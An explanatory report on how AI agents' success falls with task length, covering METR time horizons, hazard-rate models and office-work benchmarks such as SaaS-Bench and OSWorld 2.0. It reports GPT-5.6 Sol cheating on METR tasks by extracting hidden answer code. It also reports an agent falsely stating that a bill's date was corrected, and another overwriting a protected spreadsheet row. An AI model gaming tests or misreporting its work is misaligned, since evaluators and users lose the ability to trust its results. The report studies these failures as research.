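In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, again without reasoning, on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write its number in the sequence, add two integers and report whether the record's code had appeared before. It never miscounted in 8,000 steps on each of two computers. Its hazard for duplicate codes (the chance of a first mistake at a given step) rose from 0.19% in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second on one computer, and by a similar amount on the other. In the second half, the model missed many codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 records earlier, and it also began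 to report new codes as repeats. A single figure for accuracy per step would hide the difference between counting and recognising duplicates.

The model still miscounted when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record. It did so in all 20 runs on both computers, although its additions were barely affected. An agent's context contains a lot of such text, such as email signatures and search results.

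Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, used a harder task in which one wrong digit makes every later result wrong. Their agent, built on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, used 196 tool calls to compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character fingerprint. Ordinary code did the arithmetic, and the model had to pass four large numbers correctly from each call to the next. Of 34 runs that produced a fingerprint, 21 (62%) were correct. That rate corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.75% per call. At 99% per call, 14% of runs would have been correct.

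That result leaves out 71 runs that ended without a fingerprint, some of which were aborted development runs. Counting them all as failures would reduce the success rate to 20%. The model also needed its earlier reasoning in the context, and its success rate fell sharply when the software removed it. In the running-sum experiment, the reasoning models did well without their earlier reasoning, perhaps because the last reply contained the only number they needed. Shortening the context can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the next step needs the deleted text.

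Stronger models still decline on some long tasks. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of extended data analysis, accuracy falls as the analysis proceeds and as questions depend on more earlier turns. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. On 13-stage chains, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (running in Claude Code) scored about a fifth of what they scored on short chains. GPT-6 Astra declined much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex harness.

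Length does not always have this effect. In *StoreBench* (2026), agents run a simulated online shop, and six of the seven models scored higher over a full year than on short tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 0.700 to 0.976. The comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because the full-year run had no scripted crises and used a different harness. Still, several models finished the year close to the maximum score despite many opportunities for error. A shop can presumably recover from a badly managed day, unlike an MD5 calculation, where one wrong digit makes the final result wrong.

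The exception in StoreBench was Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose score fell slightly. In four of its nine attempts, it wrongly reported that a background process was running the shop, then waited instead of acting. Those four attempts averaged about 0.1, compared with about 0.8 for the other five. This one mistake lowered the score more than a steady series of small errors would have.

### Hard steps and repeated mistakes

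The formula treats all steps as equally risky. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that this is wrong even for single tokens. Most tokens follow almost automatically from the preceding text, and they cite studies in which only 5% to 10% depend on distant context. They therefore split the formula in two, with a higher error rate for the k important tokens and a much lower one for the rest:

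P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

If a 1,000-token answer has 50 important tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and errors elsewhere are negligible, the answer would be correct 61% of the time. If every token carried a 1% risk, it would be correct 0.004% of the time. When longer answers add few important tokens, the success rate falls slowly with length or levels off. Arbuzov and colleagues assembled this model from other people's findings and have not fitted it to data, so it shows how LeCun's conclusion could be wrong but doesn't prove that it is.

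Experiments on puzzles give more direct evidence that some steps carry a higher risk of error than others. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places through slides and jumps. Each model received the winning strategy and made each move in a separate call. Most moves had an error rate near zero, but on the larger puzzles a few went wrong more than half the time. Different models had trouble with different moves. Pai and Xian found a similar pattern in their long MD5 runs. Seven runs skipped the same eight of the 64 rounds, and no successful run did so.

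If only a few kinds of steps are hard for an agent, it will fail at those steps repeatedly. Its average accuracy per step is then a poor predictor of its success on a new task, because a short task may contain more hard steps than a long one.

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes that models make mistakes on repetitive tasks such as long arithmetic because small inaccuracies inside the model add up until they change the output. A formula with two adjustable numbers fit the accuracy of three 2025 models on a variety of such tasks, with some exceptions. If this explanation is right, a model can fail a long calculation even if its ability to reason is intact.

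### Repairing errors

LeCun's argument depends most on the assumption that errors are never corrected. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step fixes half of its errors before they do harm, its effective accuracy rises to 99.5%, and its chance of completing fifty steps rises from 61% to 78%. If it fixes nine errors in ten, that chance rises to 95%.

In this calculation, the chance of success still approaches zero as tasks get longer, only more slowly. If the agent can repair an old mistake at any later step, the chance of success levels off above zero. Miranda models this as a process with two states, on track and off track, and proposes testing whether it fits real systems better than LeCun's formula. Suppose an agent on track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and an agent off track has a 10% chance of recovering. The chance that the agent is on track will be about 91% after fifty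 steps and still about 91% after 5,000.

Models sometimes repair their own errors. An early forum reply, in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, argued that models' success with an "inner monologue" was enough to refute LeCun, since a model that reasons in writing can revise a wrong answer. This is a good reply to the claim that errors can only grow, but it does not show that models repair enough of them. The failed rechecks in the running-sum experiment suggest that they often do not.

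Outside information is more dependable. In another test, Serval changed one of the model's written counts to a number ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message began with the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. The proof checker in the work on Fermat's Last Theorem similarly provides outside information.

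LeCun has since made another objection, which does not depend on errors compounding. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions. If he is right, correcting errors helps least with the most serious ones, because an agent would discover a mistaken payment only after sending it. His claim is too broad, since many agents complete long software tasks that require choosing actions for their effects, but it is a fair warning about actions that nobody can undo.

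### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) shows how long a task language models can complete when their errors are repaired. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

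Their system made a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but none of the earlier history, so old mistakes could not influence it. It returned the next move and the resulting position. The system sampled several answers for each move and accepted the first answer to get three votes ahead of every other. It also threw out any answer that was too long or had the wrong format, because the model's reasoning was more likely to have gone wrong in those cases.

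If a single answer is right with probability p and has one wrong rival, the right answer wins by a margin of k votes with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). The model's error rate on short answers was around one in a thousand, which gives the following chances of completing the whole puzzle:

| Margin needed to win | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real voting) | effectively zero |
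| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

The system solved the puzzle without a wrong move. The required voting margin grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only a few more votes per step.

The calculation assumes that errors differ from one sample to the next. They mostly did here, but some moves produced the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding the suspicious answers reduced these repeated errors.

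Voting failed on Checkers Jumping because the votes shared the same errors. Pushkin and Abbé found that voting on each move in isolation let OpenAI's o4-mini solve 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces on each side, but only 16% with 12. When a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. They then had the model look eight moves ahead when votes disagreed, since a bad move may lead to a visible contradiction later. With this change, o4-mini could solve puzzles with 13 pieces on each side.

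Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a task that divides into small, simple steps, and they leave open which important tasks cannot be divided this way. A few lines of ordinary code can also solve the Towers of Hanoi. The demonstration shows that an unreliable model can be part of a very reliable system, but it is weaker evidence about whether the same system could run an office.

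Office work is harder to divide into separate calls because its current state is harder to describe. A short message can list the positions of 20 disks, which is all the information needed for the next move. When an agent pays the carrier, the right next step may depend on a corrected invoice, a delivery note or a remark from the bookkeeper. If a call includes only the invoice, the model cannot tell whether someone has already paid it, but including the whole mailbox makes the context long again.

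Voting is also harder when good answers can be worded differently. Two calls that choose the same disk and peg give identical answers, but two good emails to a supplier will use different words. The system then needs another model to decide whether they agree, and that model also makes mistakes. A choice between two invoices is easy to put to a vote, but if the correction is in a message the system never opened, every call may choose the wrong one. Voting also would not have helped with the ShellBench tasks that GPT-6 Astra failed on all three attempts.

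Checks against other records, such as the delivery notes or the bank record, give an agent information it would not get by asking the same model again. But someone has to build these checks for each kind of task, and a duplicate payment is much easier to check for than a note that leaves out something the user wanted.

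## Short and long software tasks: what METR's measurements say about failure over time

Few real jobs have a known number of steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. In February 2026 the longest measured horizon reached about 12 hours on software tasks. Whether people can safely give such an agent a one-hour job depends on how its success rate changes with task length, and researchers still disagree about that.

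### From timed people to a curve

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can grade them. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It estimates the time for tasks without reliable measurements. An agent then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

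METR fits a curve to these results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Solving for t gives the horizon for any other chance of success p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, 1/p − 1 is one quarter. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is 0.6, the curve is flatter, so the 80% horizon is only a tenth of the 50% horizon.

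The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon are the time people need for the tasks, used only as a measure of difficulty. Agents typically complete these tasks several times faster than people do.

### Horizons since March 2025

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Across models, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons but grew at about the same rate.

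Later models did far better:

| Model | When METR published the result | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours |

The newer figures are much less certain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

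GPT-5.6 Sol has three time horizon estimates because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) puts the horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are discarded (with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours), and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. The lowest is the most relevant for someone who wants to delegate work, because copying the answer in a test does not show that an agent can do the job.

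The human times are also uncertain. In a research note for METR, Alexander Barry (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The estimates METR uses when it has no timings are slightly less accurate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. The evidence that horizons have grown quickly is therefore good, but a claim like "this model can do 12-hour tasks" is only a rough estimate.

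### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, looked for a simple rule behind METR's curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard is constant: for every minute a task would take a person, the agent has the same chance of failing, however far it has got. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as with a radioactive substance. An agent with a 12-hour half-life completes half of all 12-hour tasks, a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour tasks. In general, with half-life h,

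chance of success = (1/2)^(t/h)

and setting this equal to p gives

horizon at p = h × ln(p)/ln(1/2)

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32. By the same calculation, the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. These ratios come from the p^n formula, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Ord suggests that the formula fits because long tasks are chains of subtasks.

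In early 2025 the rule fitted well enough. It predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR measured 15. It fits newer models less well. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted METR's type of curve to the data for Claude Opus 4.6 and got a 50% horizon of 664 minutes, a little below METR's own figure, with a β of about 0.61. Using those two numbers, the models give these horizons:

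| Required chance of success | Half-life model | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 hours 4 minutes | 11 hours 4 minutes |
| 80% | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 41 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 20 seconds |

The bottom row is calculated, not measured. METR does not publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

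Even the 80% figure depends on how the researcher fits the curve. Opus 4.6 failed a few tasks that take people only minutes, and a single smooth curve has to be flatter to account for those failures. Barry recalculated the curve as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but the headline 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved the model's results. When Barry tried a range of other reasonable methods, the 80% horizon varied by about a factor of two.

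### Ord changes his mind

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the constant-hazard model and concluded that an agent's hazard probably falls as it works through a task. Another analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the hazard is constant if the shape parameter k is 1, rises with time if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, at around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

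If the failure rate fell as a task went on, an agent that had got through the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second, perhaps because it had by then understood the problem or found tools that work. At a given 50% horizon, the agent would do better on long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse on short ones, because more of the failures would come early. Its 99% horizon would therefore be shorter than the model predicts.

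Ord also warned that the data leave the 99% horizon almost unknown. The Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the measurements about equally well, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. A business that needs 99 correct results in 100 can't tell from these curves how long a task it can delegate.

### Easy and hard tasks can imitate a falling hazard

A falling hazard could explain the shape of these curves, but so could variation in task difficulty. METR uses different tasks at each length, comparing one set of one-hour tasks with another set of four-hour tasks, and the tasks within each set vary in difficulty.

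Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task without failing, and a 50% chance for each hour of a hard one. These chances stay the same however long the agent has been working.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent hazard in the last hour | Two runs of the same task both succeed |
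|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% | 53% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% | 36% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% | 27% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% | 22% |

The hazard is constant within each task, but a researcher who sees only the fourth column would calculate that it falls from 30% an hour to 16%. The agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the successes at longer lengths come mainly from easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Demographers see the same effect in mortality, where frail people die first and the survivors seem to have become healthier.

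Zhao proved that if task difficulties vary enough, a curve like the one for Opus 4.6 can arise from a falling, constant or even rising hazard. More data of the same kind would not help tell them apart, because all three can produce exactly the same curve.

Running each task twice can distinguish between them. With a constant hazard, two runs of a task carry the same risk as one run of a task twice as long. This holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided the mixture is the same at every length. In the table, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 53% of the time, the same as one run of a two-hour task. Two runs of a two-hour task both succeed 36% of the time, the same as one run of a four-hour task.

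Suppose instead that all tasks of a given length are equally hard and that the hazard falls from 30% to 16%. The fourth column would look the same. But two runs of a one-hour task would both succeed only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), the same rate as a single run of between two and three hours. Two short runs are then riskier than one run of double the length, because they go through the high-hazard first hour twice. If the hazard rises within a task, two short runs are safer, because neither reaches the later part, where the hazard is higher.

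### What the repeated runs show

METR has published the outcomes of its individual runs, so Zhao could apply this test. Claude Opus 4.6 was about as likely to pass a task twice as to pass a task 1.4 times as long once (95% interval 1.2 to 1.9). A falling hazard would give a figure above two. None of the models Zhao tested had an interval entirely above two, so the repeated runs provide no evidence that the hazard falls, though, as Zhao notes, they do not rule it out.

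For some models, the results point towards a rising hazard. In METR's older data, the five most capable models (o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) all had intervals entirely below two. This held when Zhao compared only runs that METR started at different times, which guards against a shared fault, such as a broken server, making two runs fail together. In the newer data, only three of the five models that allowed this comparison had intervals entirely below two. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten most capable models had such an interval.

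These conclusions need several assumptions that the data cannot confirm:

- Two runs of the same task succeed or fail independently, apart from the task's own difficulty.
- The mixture of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.
- METR's decisions about which tasks to rerun or exclude do not distort the mixture.
- METR's formula describes the true curve.

Any statement about what happens during a task also assumes that a four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task that continues for another two hours. But a real four-hour programming task may require a difficult idea that no two-hour task needs, and an agent without that idea would fail however carefully it worked. In that case the results would show only that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time humans need, not whether agents get worse as they go.

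The time a task takes humans may be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily above that range. An increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

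Zhao's results are best read as removing the evidence that the hazard falls over time, not as showing that it rises. There is stronger evidence that some tasks are more likely to be failed than others. METR reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Failures were similarly concentrated in ShellBench's repeated runs.

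### Making the same task longer

Zhao recommends testing one task at several lengths. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, did something close to this with artificial tasks. In one, the agent follows a hidden chain by inspecting each point to learn the name of the next. The chain has 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps, all of the same kind.

Seven of the nine models succeeded every time on two-step tasks, but on 16-step tasks the best model succeeded only 33% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B's success rate fell from 100% at four steps to 87% at eight and 13% at 16. If its chance of failure were the same at every step, doubling the length from eight steps to 16 would square its success rate, giving 76%. The much lower actual rate suggests that, at least for this model, later steps were more likely to fail than earlier ones. The results are noisy, however. One small model did better with 16 steps than with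 four or eight, and the percentages appear to come from only 15 attempts each.

Mittal found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last. This is a different kind of evidence for a rising hazard, but it does not establish one, because the hazard concerns only runs that have not yet gone wrong. Mittal also found that agents seldom recover from an error. If a wrong balance carries forward, later steps count as wrong even when the agent makes no new mistake, so average accuracy would fall even with a constant hazard.

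The paper's forecasts for real work need even more care. Mittal reports a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and projects success rates of 42% for 8-step tasks, 30% for 30-step tasks and 24% for 100-step tasks. But 0.61 to the eighth power is about 0.02, so an agent with that reliability would finish about 2% of 8-step tasks and almost no 100-step tasks. The projected rates make sense only as averages over many pairings of model and task, in which a few near-perfect pairings keep the average up while most drop to zero. If so, 24% is not the chance that any particular agent completes a 100-step task. Zhao found the same confusion between a mixture and a single case in the time horizons.

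Mittal found that giving the models a shortened history made their success rate fall faster as tasks got longer. Removing earlier reasoning similarly hurt the agent's performance in the MD5 experiment.

The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were old or small for 2026. None were current leaders, so the lengths at which they collapsed are weak evidence of what a leading agent can do today.

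### A twelve-hour horizon and a one-hour job

Zhao's fitted curve gives Claude Opus 4.6 an 81% chance of success on a one-hour software task and 93% on a ten-minute one. Although its 50% horizon is 11 hours, it would fail about one in five one-hour tasks. The half-life model would predict one in sixteen. Later models probably do better, but the 50% horizon alone is not enough to tell how much better, because two models with the same horizon can have curves of different steepness.

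The 81% is also an average over easy and hard tasks. A user with a recurring job can therefore learn more by running it several times, on copies of the files, than from any published horizon. For a one-time job, the average is the better guide. The horizon is also shorter when a model must succeed repeatedly. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the same METR data, in which the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four runs is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon.

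All these figures describe tasks with clear instructions and an automatic grader. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. Someone familiar with the work might need much less time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may not be able to do two hours of that person's work. METR has also found that agents do worse on less structured tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when the grading covers the quality of the whole result.

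Success rates are lower in data from real work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They complete 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs the company's models. The curve for Opus 4.6, an older model from another company, predicts 69% success at three hours. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that METR's tasks are easier for agents than research work of the same nominal length.

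*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an estimate of what METR's trend implies for the leading models with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The ratios Naam gives correspond to 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, against 26.7 hours on the extrapolated trend. The 26.7 hours is not a METR measurement but a conversion of scores on a general index of capabilities into task lengths. Real requests may also include some that nobody could complete as written. If one request in five were like that at every length, no agent could have an 80% horizon, so a very short horizon doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is incapable. Even so, neither company's data support planning around the 26.7-hour figure.

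*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evaluations of public models in November 2026. The evaluations now include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

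## Office workflows that are nearly finished: SaaS-Bench, OSWorld 2.0 and BizAgentBench

METR's tasks are mostly technical and self-contained. Office work more often involves several programs whose records have to agree. Three benchmarks released in 2026 test agents on this kind of work and check each requirement separately, so they measure how much of a job an agent did as well as whether it finished. On SaaS-Bench and OSWorld 2.0, the best agents of early 2026 earned about half of the available points but completed few tasks on OSWorld 2.0 and almost none on SaaS-Bench.

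### Business software in a browser

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), named for "software as a service", contains 106 tasks in six fields. The tasks use 23 real open-source, web-based business programs, filled with realistic data, for work such as accounting, staff records and project management. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted candidate tasks, and human experts revised them, discarded more than half and completed the rest by hand to check that they worked. All but seven of the final tasks involve at least two programs.

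The agent receives a task description, the web addresses and the passwords. It can click, type, scroll and read pages, but it has no direct access to the databases behind them. Most tasks take an agent more than 100 steps. Weighted checks then test the results, such as whether an invoice exists and has the right amount. The checkpoint score is the weighted share of checks that pass, and a task counts as complete only if every check passes.

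In May 2026, the eleven models that attempted every task had checkpoint scores between 23% and 44%. None completed more than four of the 106 tasks (3.8%). Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each completed four, although their checkpoint scores were 43.9% and 37.0%. Nobody appears to have published results for later models, so these numbers describe agents from the first half of 2026.

The most common failed check was for a record that the agent had never created. Agents also passed fewer checks on the later parts of a task than on the earlier parts. The average score was 65% on tasks with six checks or fewer and 27% on tasks with 18 or more, though tasks with many checks also tended to involve more programs and steps.

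### One wrong date

One of the finance tasks is an expense claim for $10,350. The agent has to approve the claim in the staff system, enter it in an accounting program as a bill dated 20 March 2026, pay the bill, and log the finished job in a customer database. Claude Opus 4.6 approved the right claim, entered the right amounts and paid the bill in full, but it dated the bill 19 March.

At step 124 of 210, the agent opened the bill, noticed the wrong date and clicked the button to edit it, but it never checked that the correction had taken effect. By step 165 it had paid the bill and ticked it off its to-do list, and its final report described the bill as "dated 2026-03-20". The run earned 16 of 20 points and counted as a failure.

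A one-day error in a bill's date would matter little to most businesses, and a bookkeeper could correct it in a minute. The false report does more damage, because the bookkeeper then has no reason to check the bill. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare every field with the original request, which is much of the work they had hoped to hand over.

The run also failed a second check, and Shi and colleagues describe only one of the two failures as a genuine agent error. The best run by another model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, also scored 16 points. If a fault in the test caused the second failure, the run would have failed even with the correct date, and the benchmark's completion rates may be somewhat too low.

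### Four kinds of failure

Shi and colleagues give four explanations for the low completion rates. A long task gives an agent many chances to make a mistake that causes the whole task to fail, mistakes in one program spread to others, agents misjudge their own progress, and separate runs of the same task proceed differently. The expense claim shows both a single mistake of this kind and a misjudgement of progress.

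In their example of a spreading mistake, the agent must record a software consultancy's client, the company Arcturus Digital, as a customer, then attach two invoices, a payment and other entries to it. The accounting program's form accepts both companies and individuals. Claude Opus 4.6 filled in the name of the client's contact, Elena Vasquez, as well as the company name, and spent twelve steps struggling with the menu that sets the display name. It eventually created an individual customer called Elena Vasquez and attached all the later records to her.

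The program showed no error. When the agent opened a balance report, it found "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected $55,000 and concluded that the accounts were right. The grader searched for a company called Arcturus Digital and found nothing. The customer check was worth one point out of 33, but four more checks depended on it, so the agent lost ten points.

Searching by exact name is a strict way to grade this, because a person reading the balance report would probably have understood whose money it was. The mistake is still real, because anyone who later looked up the company's account would not find its invoices. Six of the nine models in the paper's comparison failed to create the company as a customer. The other three created it correctly but got invoices, dates or the balance wrong.

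In an example from Shi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted a staff grievance task three times from the same starting state and earned 0, 6 and 19 of 28 points. They suggest that small differences in early decisions, such as whether to keep trying an unfamiliar form or move on, can leave the agent with too few steps later.

### From two minutes to an hour and a half

The original OSWorld test gives an agent a real desktop, which it sees through screenshots and controls with a mouse and keyboard. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, the checked version of that test. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the top system at 90.2% in August. A typical task takes a person about two minutes and seldom involves more than one or two programs, so these scores don't show that agents can do most of what a person does at a computer.

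In June, Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab released a much longer test, described in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026). Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls on each, compared with about 30 steps in the original OSWorld. The agent often has to gather information from several places. In one task, it files a reimbursement claim by following a guide, matching receipts in an email account to bank charges, and finding the employee's details in an earlier claim. A new email may arrive while it works and change what the claim should contain. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is played by another language model.

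Graders check an average of 27 points per task, and completion is again all-or-nothing.

| Model | Date of result | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | June 2026 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | listed in December 2026 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | listed in December 2026 | 44.3% | 77.7% |

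The last two rows come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard; Snorkel helped develop the benchmark. Progress since June has clearly been fast, but its exact size is uncertain. Snorkel also lists a second result for Opus 5 at the same maximum effort, in which it completed 31.4% of tasks. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, warns that the June and August versions of the benchmark differ in tasks and grading.

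Companies' own figures are even harder to compare. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but according to Steel.dev this is a partial score on only the tasks that run offline. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of tasks, but Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading. The best agents in late 2026 therefore probably complete between 30% and 45% of tasks.

The models completed far fewer of the longer tasks. In June, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in Yuan and colleagues' comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a task longer than that. Partial scores on long tasks remained high, so the agents still did useful parts of the work.

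### Easy for people, hard for agents

The time a task takes people does not fully explain how hard it is for agents. Yuan and colleagues called a task easy for people if it takes under half an hour, and easy for agents if five models averaged a partial score above 70%. Of the tasks that were easy for people, only 11% were easy for agents, while 44% were hard for them, with an average partial score below 30%. These percentages fit a group of just nine, 18 or 27 tasks, so they are imprecise, but they show that a task people can finish quickly can be a poor choice for an agent.

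One such difficulty is timing. On a hotel booking page, a promotional window drifts across the screen, and the user has to close it. A person does this without thinking. The agent takes a screenshot and finds the close button, but by the time it clicks, the button has moved. The agent understood the page correctly, but it would need to look more often or act faster.

More commonly, agents missed a change in the task itself. In a purchase-order task, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is working, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file with code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. Claude Opus 4.7 preserved the spreadsheet's structure but missed an approval in one of the messages. Both did much of the work, but neither produced an order list that the business could use without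 checking it again.

Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from problems and repairing mistakes. Yuan and colleagues see this as an obvious place to improve, but more time for repair would help only if agents also got better at detecting their mistakes.

### How much of an unfinished job is done

A partial score of 55% sounds like a job that is half done, but it averages completed tasks with unfinished ones. Each completed task counts as 100%, so the average for the rest is lower:

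average on unfinished tasks = (partial score − share completed) / (1 − share completed)

| Benchmark and model | Completed | Partial score | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaaS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.8% | 43.9% | 42% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | 60% |

The expense claim, at 80%, was therefore much closer to completion than a typical failure. The most frustrating runs are nearly finished, and more failures are like this as models improve, but many unfinished tasks still lack half of what the user asked for, and some lack all of it. In Yuan and colleagues' analysis of agents' behaviour, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 31%.

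Points also don't measure how useful the work is. A finance department could return a reimbursement claim because one receipt is missing, even if every amount is right. Partial work is more useful when a person will finish it and can see where the agent stopped. An honest final report is therefore valuable, but the agent that processed the expense claim did not give one.

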